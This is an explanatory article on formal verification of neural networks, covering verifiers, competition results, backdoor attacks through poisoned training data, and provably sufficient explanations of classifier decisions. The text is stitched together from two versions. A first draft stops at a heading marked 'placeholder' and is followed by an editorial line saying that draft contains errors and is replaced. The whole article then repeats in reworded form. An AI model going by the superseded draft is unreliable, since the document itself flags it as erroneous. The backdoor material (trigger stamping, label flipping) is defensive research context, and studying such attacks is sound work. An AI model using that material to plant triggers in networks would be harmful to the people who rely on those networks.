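# Formal explanations of neural network decisions and formal defences against backdoor attacks

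## Network verification and backdoor attacks: the background

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a stated set, whereas testing shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried. Researchers took verification from hardware and software engineering in the 2010s, at first to prove safety properties of small control networks.

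Network verification has two further uses, explanation and defence against backdoors. Explanation here means finding a set of input features that provably fixes a network's decision. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network and later switches on with a secret pattern. Both uses involve the same kind of mathematical question about a network and the same programs for answering it.

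### Classifiers, queries and an example network

A feedforward classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through layers of simple units called neurons. If a<sub>i−1</sub> is the list of values that leaves one layer, the next layer computes

a<sub>i</sub> = φ(W<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i−1</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>),

where training has fixed the weights W<sub>i</sub> and the biases b<sub>i</sub>, and φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Much of the verification literature concerns the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Such a unit is "off" and outputs zero when z is zero or negative. When z is positive the unit is "on" and passes z through unchanged. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's output.

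A network small enough to work by hand has three inputs x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and two classes, A and B. With two classes only the difference between the scores matters. This difference is the margin, m:

m = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 2·ReLU(x3 − 0.5) − 0.5

The network outputs A when the margin m is positive and B otherwise. Its first hidden unit is on only when x1 and x2 sum to more than 1, and its second only when x3 exceeds 0.5. At the input (1,1,0), the margin is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the output is A. At (0,0,0), both units are off, so the margin is −0.5 and the output is B.

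A verification query is the question whether a network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. A verifier, the program that takes the query, can return one of three answers:

- "proved": the property holds for every input in the set;
- a counterexample: a concrete input in the set for which the property fails;
- "unknown": the program ran out of time, or its method was too coarse to decide.

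A verifier is sound if it never wrongly returns "proved", and complete if it can in principle settle every query. Most tools search for an input that violates the property. They report "sat" (satisfiable) if they find one and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) if they prove that none exists, so "unsat" means the property holds.

Local robustness is the property researchers have studied most. A network F is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The set of these x′ is called the perturbation domain. Distance usually means the largest change in any single feature, so the perturbation domain is a box around x.

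For the example network at (1,1,0) with radius 0.1, x1 and x2 range over [0.9, 1] and x3 over [0, 0.1], because inputs must lie between 0 and 1. Then x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1, and the first unit outputs this value unchanged. The second unit receives at most 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so it outputs 0. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.3, which proves that the output is A throughout the box. With radius 0.3, the same query fails because the margin at (0.7, 0.7, 0) is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the output there is B.

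### How verifiers reach an answer

The proof at radius 0.1 used bound propagation. This method starts with lower and upper limits on each input and computes guaranteed limits on each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. To find a lower limit on the value a neuron receives, it uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The method takes little more computation than running the network. It is sound but not complete, because plain intervals don't capture how neurons depend on each other.

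In the example network each input feeds only one unit, so intervals lose nothing there. They do lose precision in a network whose output is ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1), with both inputs in [0,1]. Neither unit ever receives a negative input, so the output equals x2, which never falls below 0. Interval arithmetic gives the first unit the range [0, 2], the second the range [0, 1], and the difference the range [−1, 2]. A query about whether the output always stays above −0.5 therefore returns "unknown", though the answer is yes. Stronger versions carry linear expressions in the inputs through the layers instead of numbers, so here the x1 terms cancel and the property can be proved. Real networks have many units that are on for some inputs in the box and off for others, and each of these forces an approximation that carries into later layers.

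Exact search removes the approximation by treating each unit's on and off states separately. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine whether it violates the property. In the example network at (0,0,0) with radius 0.6, all three inputs range over [0, 0.6] and each of the two units can be on or off, which makes four cases. With both off, the margin is −0.5. With only the first on, it is at most 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and with only the second on, at most 2·0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3. With both on, it is at most 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. No case gives a positive margin, which proves B for the whole box.

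Verifiers organise this search in three main ways. Marabou, as Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe it, belongs to the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) tradition. It stores the network and the negated property as one set of constraints, splits on a ReLU, and checks whether the linear constraints in that case still have a solution. It backtracks when they do not. A mixed-integer program hands the same cases to a general optimiser. For a unit with input z between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u, it introduces a variable d that must be 0 or 1 and requires the output h to satisfy

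h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and d = 0 forces h = 0. The third method, branch and bound, runs bound propagation first and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose. It splits either by fixing one ReLU as on or off or by cutting the input box in two, then computes tighter bounds on each part and repeats.

The families overlap a good deal in practice. Marabou reruns bound propagation at every new search state and uses the resulting tighter bounds in the search, and it can also pass a whole query to a mixed-integer solver. Exact search on a ReLU network is complete given unlimited time, but every undecided unit can double the number of cases, and the problem is computationally hard in the worst case. A complete verifier with a time limit will therefore return "unknown" on some queries.

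### What size of network current verifiers handle

The best evidence on how well verification tools scale comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2025 round, in which eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the July 2026 round, which ranked thirteen tools on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries. A correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150.

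The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the regular queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two Stony Brook researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second, settling 3,108 queries with no wrong answers. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks.

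| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
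| Residual network, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGGNet16, ImageNet images | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Here the 138-million-parameter VGGNet16 looks easier to verify than transformers about two thousand times smaller. Part of this difference is real, because a transformer multiplies intermediate values together and passes them through functions that are not piecewise linear, so splitting units into on and off cases is not enough to settle a query. But the selection of queries also matters. The transformer benchmark excludes every query that a basic bound-propagation method could already prove, and allows 100 seconds for each of the rest. The VGGNet16 queries were not filtered this way, some of them alter only a single pixel, and the time budget averages 20 minutes per query. The 18 proofs cover only 18 boxes of inputs,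 not the network's behaviour in general.

Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer queries as proved. I would not rely on that figure in a safety case, because the designers had also removed nearly all the queries with counterexamples, leaving few that could expose a tool that wrongly reports queries as proved. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

In a less selective test, one benchmark proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six moderately sized image classifiers trained for provable robustness. Each image was allowed up to 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. A comparison with SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, shows how much the winner's results depend on splitting. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples by gradient ascent and then tries bound propagation once, without splitting. It produced 544 proofs on the regular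 benchmarks, compared with the winner's 1,982, although it also ran on easier-to-program hardware without a graphics processor.

Language tasks are nearly absent from the table. Its sentence classifier has 128 hidden units and takes as input 30 numbers that summarise a sentence. The verification query does not include the language model that computes those numbers from the text.

Soundness, as defined, applies to the method, and the programs that implement it can still have bugs. Even α,β-CROWN had one answer marked wrong, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where gradient search rarely finds them. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94 answers marked wrong, including missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic also cause disagreements.

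### Backdoor attacks

A backdoored network gives correct outputs on ordinary inputs but outputs a class chosen by the attacker, the target class, whenever the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes how an attacker could supply such a network. Training a large network is expensive, so a user sends the architecture and training data to an outside company, or downloads a network that a stranger has already trained. The user does not entirely trust the supplier, so they test the network on held-out data and accept it only if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. The attacker aims to pass this test and still control the output whenever the trigger is present.

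An attacker can plant a backdoor without running the training. *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker only adds a small portion of altered examples to the training data, a technique known as data poisoning. The attacker copies some training images, stamps the trigger on each (a white square in the bottom right corner, say) and changes the label to the target class. Training then adjusts the weights to fit both the clean and the altered examples. The square is the only feature that the altered images share and the clean ones lack, so the easiest way to fit both is to respond to the square. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) notes that an attacker with access to the finished network can also edit its weights directly.

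The example network shows why accuracy on clean data is not evidence for or against a backdoor. Suppose x3 stays below 0.5 in every example the user owns. The second hidden unit is then off on all those inputs, and the network's outputs match those of a simpler network with margin ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5, so testing on such data cannot distinguish the two. But setting x3 to 1 is a trigger with target class A, because the example network's margin is then at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for any x1 and x2, and its output is always A.

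Experiments bear this out on real images. Gu and colleagues trained a US street-sign classifier to treat a sticker such as a yellow Post-it note as a trigger, and its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point or so. <br>

### Why robustness at tested points leaves room for a trigger

placeholder

The draft above broke off partway and contains errors. This is the complete section, which replaces it.

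## Network verification and backdoor attacks: the background

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a stated set, whereas testing only shows how it behaved on the inputs somebody tried. Researchers adopted the idea from hardware and software engineering in the 2010s, at first to prove safety properties of small control networks.

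Two further uses have developed alongside that one. The first is explanation, which here means finding a set of input features that provably fixes a network's decision. The second is defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network and later triggers with a secret pattern. Both uses involve answering the same kind of mathematical question about a network, largely with the same programs.

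### Classifiers, queries and an example network

A feedforward classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through layers of simple units called neurons. If a_(i−1) is the list of values that leaves one layer, the next layer computes

a_i = φ(W_i · a_(i−1) + b_i),

where training has fixed the weights W_i and the biases b_i, and φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Much of the verification literature concerns the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Such a unit is "off" and outputs zero when z is zero or negative. When z is positive, the unit is "on" and passes z through unchanged. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's output.

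A network small enough to work by hand has three inputs x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and two classes, A and B. With two classes only the difference between the scores matters. This difference is the margin, m:

m = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 2·ReLU(x3 − 0.5) − 0.5

The network outputs A when the margin m is positive and B otherwise. Its first hidden unit is on only when x1 + x2 is more than 1, and its second only when x3 is more than 0.5. At the input (1,1,0), m is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the output is A. At (0,0,0), both units are off and m is −0.5, so the output is B.

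A verification query is the question whether a network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. A verifier, the program that takes the query, can return one of three answers:

- "proved": the property holds for every input in the set;
- a counterexample: a concrete input in the set for which the property fails;
- "unknown": the program ran out of time, or its method was too coarse to decide.

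A verifier is sound if it never wrongly returns "proved", and complete if it can in principle settle every query. Most tools search for an input that violates the property. They report "sat" (satisfiable) if they find one and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) if they prove that none exists, which means the property holds.

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A network F is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The set of these x′ is the perturbation domain. Distance is often defined as the largest change in any single feature, so the perturbation domain is a box around x.

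In the example network, a radius of 0.1 around (1,1,0) lets x1 and x2 vary over [0.9, 1] and x3 over [0, 0.1], since inputs must stay between 0 and 1. The first unit receives x1 + x2 − 1, which lies between 0.8 and 1, and outputs it unchanged. The second unit receives at most 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and outputs 0. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.3 throughout the box, which proves that the output is A. With a radius of 0.3 the property fails, because at (0.7, 0.7, 0) the margin is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the output is B.

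### How verifiers reach an answer

The proof at radius 0.1 used bound propagation. This method starts from a lower and an upper limit on each input and computes guaranteed limits on each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. To find the lowest value a neuron can receive, it uses the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. This takes little more computation than running the network. The method is sound but not complete, because plain intervals do not record how neurons depend on each other.

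In the example network each input feeds only one unit, so intervals lose nothing there, but they can lose precision when units share an input. Suppose the output is ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1), with both inputs in [0, 1]. Neither unit ever receives a negative value, so the output equals x2 and never falls below 0. Interval arithmetic gives the first unit the range [0, 2], the second the range [0, 1], and the difference the range [−1, 2]. It therefore returns "unknown" when asked whether the output always stays above −0.5, although it does. Stronger versions carry linear expressions in the inputs through the layers instead of numeric bounds, so the x1 terms cancel and the method can prove the bound. However, real networks have many units that are on for some inputs in the box and off for others, and each of these forces an approximation that carries into later layers.

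Exact search avoids the approximation by treating each unit's on and off cases separately. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is an ordinary linear function, and linear programming can determine whether it violates the property. In the example network at (0,0,0) with radius 0.6, all three inputs vary over [0, 0.6]. Each of the two units can now be on or off, which makes four cases. With both off, the margin is −0.5. With only the first on, it is at most 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and with only the second on, at most 2·0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3. With both on, it is at most 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. No case gives a positive margin, which proves B for the whole box.

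Verifiers organise this search in several ways. Marabou, as Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Marabou 2.0*, belongs to the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) tradition. It stores the network and the negated property as one set of constraints, splits on a ReLU, checks whether the constraints in that case still have a solution, and backtracks when they do not. A mixed-integer program hands the same cases to a general optimiser. For a unit whose input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, it introduces a variable d that must be 0 or 1 and requires the output h to satisfy

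h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and setting d = 0 forces h = 0. Branch and bound runs bound propagation first and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose. It either treats one ReLU as on in one part and off in the other, or cuts the input box in two. It then computes tighter bounds on each part and repeats.

The families overlap a good deal in practice. Marabou reruns bound propagation at every new state of its search and uses the tighter bounds in the search. It can also pass a whole query to a mixed-integer solver. Exact search on a ReLU network is complete given unlimited time, but every undecided unit can double the number of cases, and the problem is computationally hard in the worst case, so a complete verifier with a time limit will return "unknown" on some queries.

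### What size of network current verifiers handle

The best evidence on scale comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked thirteen tools on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer, got nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

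The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the regular queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two Stony Brook researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108 and no penalties. The winner's results on seven of the benchmarks give an idea of the range:

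| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, mostly ±1 weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
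| Residual network, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGGNet16, ImageNet images | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The 138-million-parameter VGGNet16 looks easier here than the transformers, which are nearly two thousand times smaller. This is partly because a transformer multiplies intermediate values together and passes them through functions that are not piecewise linear, so splitting units into on and off cases is not enough to complete a proof. But the choice of queries also matters. The transformer benchmark excludes queries that a basic bound-propagation method could easily prove, and allows 100 seconds for each of the rest. Some of the VGGNet16 queries alter only a single pixel, and their time budget averages 20 minutes. The 18 VGGNet16 proofs cover only 18 sets of images, not the network's behaviour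 in general.

Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer queries as proved. This result deserves little weight because the designers had also removed most of the queries with counterexamples, leaving few on which a wrong "proved" could be detected. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition.

A less selective measurement comes from a benchmark of six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, uses a gradient-based search for counterexamples and then bound propagation without splitting. Comparing it with the winner gives some idea of how much branching contributes. SuperSimple produced 544 proofs on the regular benchmarks and the winner produced 1,982, although SuperSimple also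 ran without a graphics processor.

The table includes almost no language processing. Its sentence classifiers have 128 hidden units each and receive 30 numbers that summarise a sentence. The verification query does not include the language model that computes those numbers from the text.

A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. The organisers penalised even α,β-CROWN once, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where standard searches rarely find them. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, received 94 penalties, which can be for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also cause disagreement.

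### Backdoor attacks

A backdoored network gives correct outputs on ordinary inputs but outputs a class chosen by the attacker (the target class) whenever the input contains a particular pattern (the trigger). *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes two ways a user might acquire such a network. Because training is expensive, the user either sends the architecture and training data to an outside company or downloads a network that a stranger has already trained. The user does not fully trust the supplier and accepts the network only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a set level. The attacker must therefore supply a network that passes this check and still outputs the target class when the trigger is present.

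*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who does not run the training and only adds a small portion of altered examples to the training data, a technique called data poisoning. Typically the attacker takes some training images, stamps the trigger on each (a white square in the bottom right corner, say) and changes the label to the target class. Training then adjusts the weights to fit both the clean and the altered examples. Since all the altered images have the square and the clean ones don't, a network can fit both by responding to it. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) notes that an attacker who has the finished network can also modify it directly.

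The example network shows why a user cannot detect a trigger by measuring accuracy on clean data. Suppose x3 is below 0.5 in every example the user owns. The second hidden unit is then off on all those inputs, and the outputs exactly match those of a simpler network with margin ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5, so testing on such data cannot distinguish the two networks. But when x3 = 1, the example network's margin is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for any x1 and x2, so the output is always A, and setting x3 to 1 works as a trigger with target class A.

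Backdoor attacks also worked in experiments with real images. Gu and colleagues built a US street-sign classifier that responded to triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, and its accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%. Retraining a backdoored network for Swedish signs did not remove the backdoor, and the network performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. Sun and colleagues poisoned six small networks, four for handwritten digits and two for German traffic signs. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 92.0% to 98.7%, and the attack success rate, the share of trigger-bearing images that a network assigns to the target class, ranged from 98.9% to 100%.

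### Why robustness at tested points leaves room for a trigger

Replacing the accuracy check with proofs of local robustness around the test images does not work against backdoors, mostly because the proofs cover small changes to every feature, while a trigger makes a large change to a few. In the competition's transformer benchmark, for example, no pixel may change by more than 1/255 of its range. A white square stamped on a dark background changes its pixels by nearly the whole range, so the stamped image lies far outside the region that the proof covers.

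For instance, the case analysis above proved that the example network outputs B everywhere within 0.6 of (0,0,0), a very large radius for inputs that only run from 0 to 1. The network still outputs A at (0,0,1). The proof is correct because the trigger lies outside that radius.

Failure of local robustness is not evidence of a backdoor either. An attack on a single input succeeds if some small change, made to measure for that input, alters the output. A backdoor needs one change that works across many inputs. Sun and colleagues write the condition for a set T of correctly classified test images as follows: there is a stamping operation p and a target class y such that

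f(p(x)) = y for every x in T.

A backdoor trigger is a single pattern p that must work on every image in a set T. An honestly trained network may have a different weak spot near every image but no pattern that works on all of them. To rule out a trigger, a verifier has to consider every pattern the attacker might have used, at full strength, and its joint effect on many images, which is a larger query than robustness at any one image.

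Mathematics alone also cannot determine whether a trigger is malicious. In the example network, x3 might be good evidence for class A. For a related reason, Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain possible even if a defence against small adversarial changes is found, because people build neural networks partly to recognise inputs with some property and treat them differently.

### Where the two uses came from

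The exact solvers began with *Reluplex*, an SMT solver from a Stanford team that could prove facts about a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. The essay *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017), by a member of the Intel group that sponsored the work, gives the example that if another plane is near and approaching from the left, the network will always advise a right turn. Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. *BadNets*, also published in 2017, presents its attack as a reason to develop techniques for verifying and inspecting networks.

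SafeDNN, a project of NASA's Robust Software Engineering group, dealt with both explanation and security. It aimed to ensure that systems built on neural networks are "safe, robust and interpretable", according to the NASA abstract *Understanding and Verifying Neural Networks*. Pasareanu's slides for the project, *SafeDNN*, list three obstacles: tiny changes to an input can alter the output, the reasons for a network's output are poorly understood, and there is seldom a written specification to check against.

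The project dealt with the missing specifications by extracting them from the network. Its Prophecy technique infers rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the output has this property", and a solver such as Reluplex can then try to prove each rule. One obvious rule for the example network is that if both hidden units are off, the output is B. The researchers used such rules both to explain image classifiers and to break long proofs into shorter ones. For the collision-avoidance network, they proved that an input condition implied a pattern of on and off neurons, and that this pattern implied the desired output. Together, the two steps proved a property on which a single direct query had timed out.

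SafeDNN also produced a robustness verifier that gave up completeness for speed. Pasareanu reports that, on densely connected networks with robust training, it ran about a thousand times faster than one exact method and ten thousand times faster than another. It returned "unknown" in 3–5% of cases, while the exact methods timed out in 10–100%. Another strand of the project used constraint solving to repair faulty networks, including those trained on poisoned data, by making small changes to their weights. Two members of the project, Gopinath and Pasareanu, later wrote *VPN* with Sun and Usman.

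Researchers can produce formal explanations by calling an existing verifier as a subroutine. Wu and colleagues list this among the applications of the verifier Marabou. A procedure sends Marabou a series of queries and builds up a subset of input features that is provably sufficient, by itself, for the network's output.

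## Which input features guarantee a decision

A sufficient explanation is a set of input features which, held at their actual values, guarantees the decision however the other features vary in the perturbation domain. For a network F, an input x and a perturbation domain D around x, a set S of features is sufficient if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in D that agrees with x on all the features in S.

Checking whether a given S guarantees the decision takes a single verification query. The input set is D with the features in S fixed to their values in x, and the property is that the class stays the same. This is ordinary local robustness when S is empty. If S contains every feature, the property holds trivially because x is the only input left, so an explanation is informative only if it omits at least one feature.

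Researchers therefore look for small explanations, which can be minimal or minimum. A sufficient explanation is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient explanation has fewer features. Every minimum explanation is minimal, but a minimal explanation can have more features than a minimum one.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines a sufficient set S as minimal if no single feature can be removed without making it insufficient. Testing one feature at a time is enough because adding a feature to a sufficient set only narrows the inputs to check, so the set stays sufficient. If S is insufficient without one feature, it is therefore also insufficient without that feature and others.

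### From prime implicants to neural networks

A classifier with yes/no features computes a logical formula over them. In logic, an implicant of a formula is a set of feature values that makes the formula true whatever the other features are. An implicant is prime if removing any of its values would break this guarantee. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used prime implicants to explain classifiers that compute the probability of a class and output "yes" when it passes a threshold. They convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a branching graph of questions that leads to the same decisions, and then read the prime implicants off the diagram.

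Their running example is a university admissions classifier with four features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam, and good grades. It admits an applicant who has all four, and there are three minimal explanations for this:

- work experience and grades;
- work experience, first-time application and exam;
- first-time application, exam and grades.

Only the first is minimum.

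The conversion step limits this method. Shih and colleagues prove that this conversion is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, the simplest kind they consider. This means that no efficient algorithm is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They guarantee only that the diagram for n yes/no features has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, which is manageable for 16 features but not for an image with hundreds of pixels.

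Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided the conversion by putting the question to a solver directly. They write the network as a set of constraints N, the values of the features in S as constraints C, and the decision as E. The set S is sufficient exactly when

C ∧ N ∧ ¬E

has no solution, in other words when the solver returns "unsat". Abduction is the logician's term for finding hypotheses that entail an observation. Here the hypotheses are feature values and the observation is the network's output, which is why much of the literature calls sufficient explanations "abductive". For ReLU networks they used a mixed-integer encoding much like the one in the previous section, but any verifier that can settle the query will do.

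### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a minimal explanation is to start with all the features and try to remove them one by one:

1. Set S to the full set of features and choose an order in which to try them.
2. Take the next feature i and ask the verifier whether S without i is sufficient.
3. If the verifier returns "proved", remove i from S, so that i stays free from then on. If it returns a counterexample, keep i fixed.
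4. Stop after the last feature and return S.

One pass over the features is enough. When the verifier returns a counterexample for feature i, later steps only free more features, so the counterexample remains valid and i can never be dropped. If the verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm keeps the feature, and the resulting set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

Here is the algorithm on the example network at (1,1,0), where the output is A, with every free feature allowed its whole range [0,1]:

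| Feature tried | Features free in the query | Lowest margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | −0.5, at (0,1,0) | keep x1 |
| x2 | x2 | −0.5, at (1,0,0) | keep x2 |
| x3 | x3 | 0.5, at (1,1,0) | free x3 |

The algorithm returns {x1, x2} regardless of the order in which it tests the features. Changing x1 alone can change the output to B, so every sufficient set must contain x1. The same is true of x2, so {x1, x2} is the only minimal explanation.

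At (1,1,1), the result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. The output is again A, but here either hidden unit alone guarantees it. If the algorithm tries x1 first, x3 is still fixed at 1, so the margin never falls below 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The verifier proves the query, and x1 becomes free. The same bound frees x2. Freeing x3 as well would allow (0,0,0), where the output is B, so x3 stays fixed and the result is {x3}. If the algorithm tries x3 first, x1 and x2 are still fixed at 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 and x3 becomes free. Neither x1 nor x2 can then be freed, because (0,1,0) and (1,0,0) both give B, and the result is {x1, x2}. Both sets are minimal, but only {x3} is minimum. Of the six possible orders, the two that start with x3 give the larger set.

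The order in which the algorithm frees pixels visibly changes the explanation of an image. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units, to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. A minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average and contained 64% of the image's 784 pixels. When the algorithm worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The researchers call this "perfectly correct from the logical perspective" but concede that it may give a user no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. Freeing the pixels furthest from the centre first, or the dark pixels first, led to different explanations of the same decisions.

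### VeriX: a better order, and a counterfactual for each feature

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, built the deletion algorithm on top of the verifier Marabou. (They call their explanations "optimal", meaning minimal, not minimum.) VeriX tries the pixels in order from least to most sensitive. To measure sensitivity, before any verification, it replaces each pixel in turn, either with zero or with its value reversed, and records how much the network's confidence in its output drops. The network should tolerate changes to many insensitive pixels at once, so trying those first should free more pixels in total. This heuristic doesn't guarantee a minimum explanation.

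VeriX also saves the verifier's counterexamples. Each feature in the explanation is there because the verifier found an input with a different output, and this input is a counterfactual. At (1,1,0) in the example network, the user would receive the explanation {x1, x2} with the counterfactuals (0,1,0) for x1 and (1,0,0) for x2. The counterfactuals require no extra computation, since the algorithm already needs them to build the explanation.

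These counterfactuals are not necessarily the smallest changes that alter the decision, because a counterexample may change any of the features already freed as well as the one under test. At (1,1,1), with the order x1, x2, x3, the verifier could return (0,0,0) as the counterfactual for x3, although changing x1 and x3 alone is enough. The counterfactuals may also look unrealistic. Wu and colleagues suggest that a suitable radius will keep them within the distribution of real data. This seems optimistic for images, because even a small box around a photograph contains noise patterns that no camera would produce.

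For the main experiments, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units on handwritten digits (92.3% accuracy) and a small convolutional network on ten classes of German traffic signs (93.8%). They allowed each pixel to change by 5% of its range for digits and 0.5% for signs, and gave each query up to 300 seconds. They compared the sensitivity order with a random one, and Marabou's complete search with a version that used only bound propagation. The table gives the average size of an explanation and the time to compute it.

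| Images | Order of pixels | Complete search | Bound propagation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (784 pixels) | sensitivity | 181 pixels, 175 s | 331 pixels, 106 s |
| Digits | random | 294 pixels, 157 s | 467 pixels, 100 s |
| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | sensitivity | 357 pixels, 854 s | 385 pixels, 858 s |
| Traffic signs | random | 384 pixels, 814 s | 400 pixels, 816 s |

Sorting by sensitivity made explanations 39% smaller than a random order did for digits, but only 7% smaller for traffic signs. Wu and colleagues also tried 100 random orders on each of the first ten test digits, and the sensitivity order nearly always gave a smaller explanation. The choice of verifier made a large difference for digits but little for signs. They attribute the small difference for signs to the 0.5% radius, at which bound propagation is usually tight enough to settle the query without any search.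 LIME and Anchors, two methods that estimate important features by sampling, took less than half a minute per image but returned larger sets with no guarantee.

The number of queries grows with the number of pixels, and each query becomes harder as the network grows. Explaining a convolutional network's decisions with a 3% radius and complete search took about 83 minutes per digit and 3.6 hours per traffic sign. For a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU units, the researchers used bound propagation alone, which took 2.4 hours per image and no longer guaranteed that the explanation was minimal. In *Formal XAI*, Bassan presents scaling as the field's central difficulty, since every query is NP-hard and even a minimal explanation requires one query per feature. Later algorithms reduce the computation considerably.

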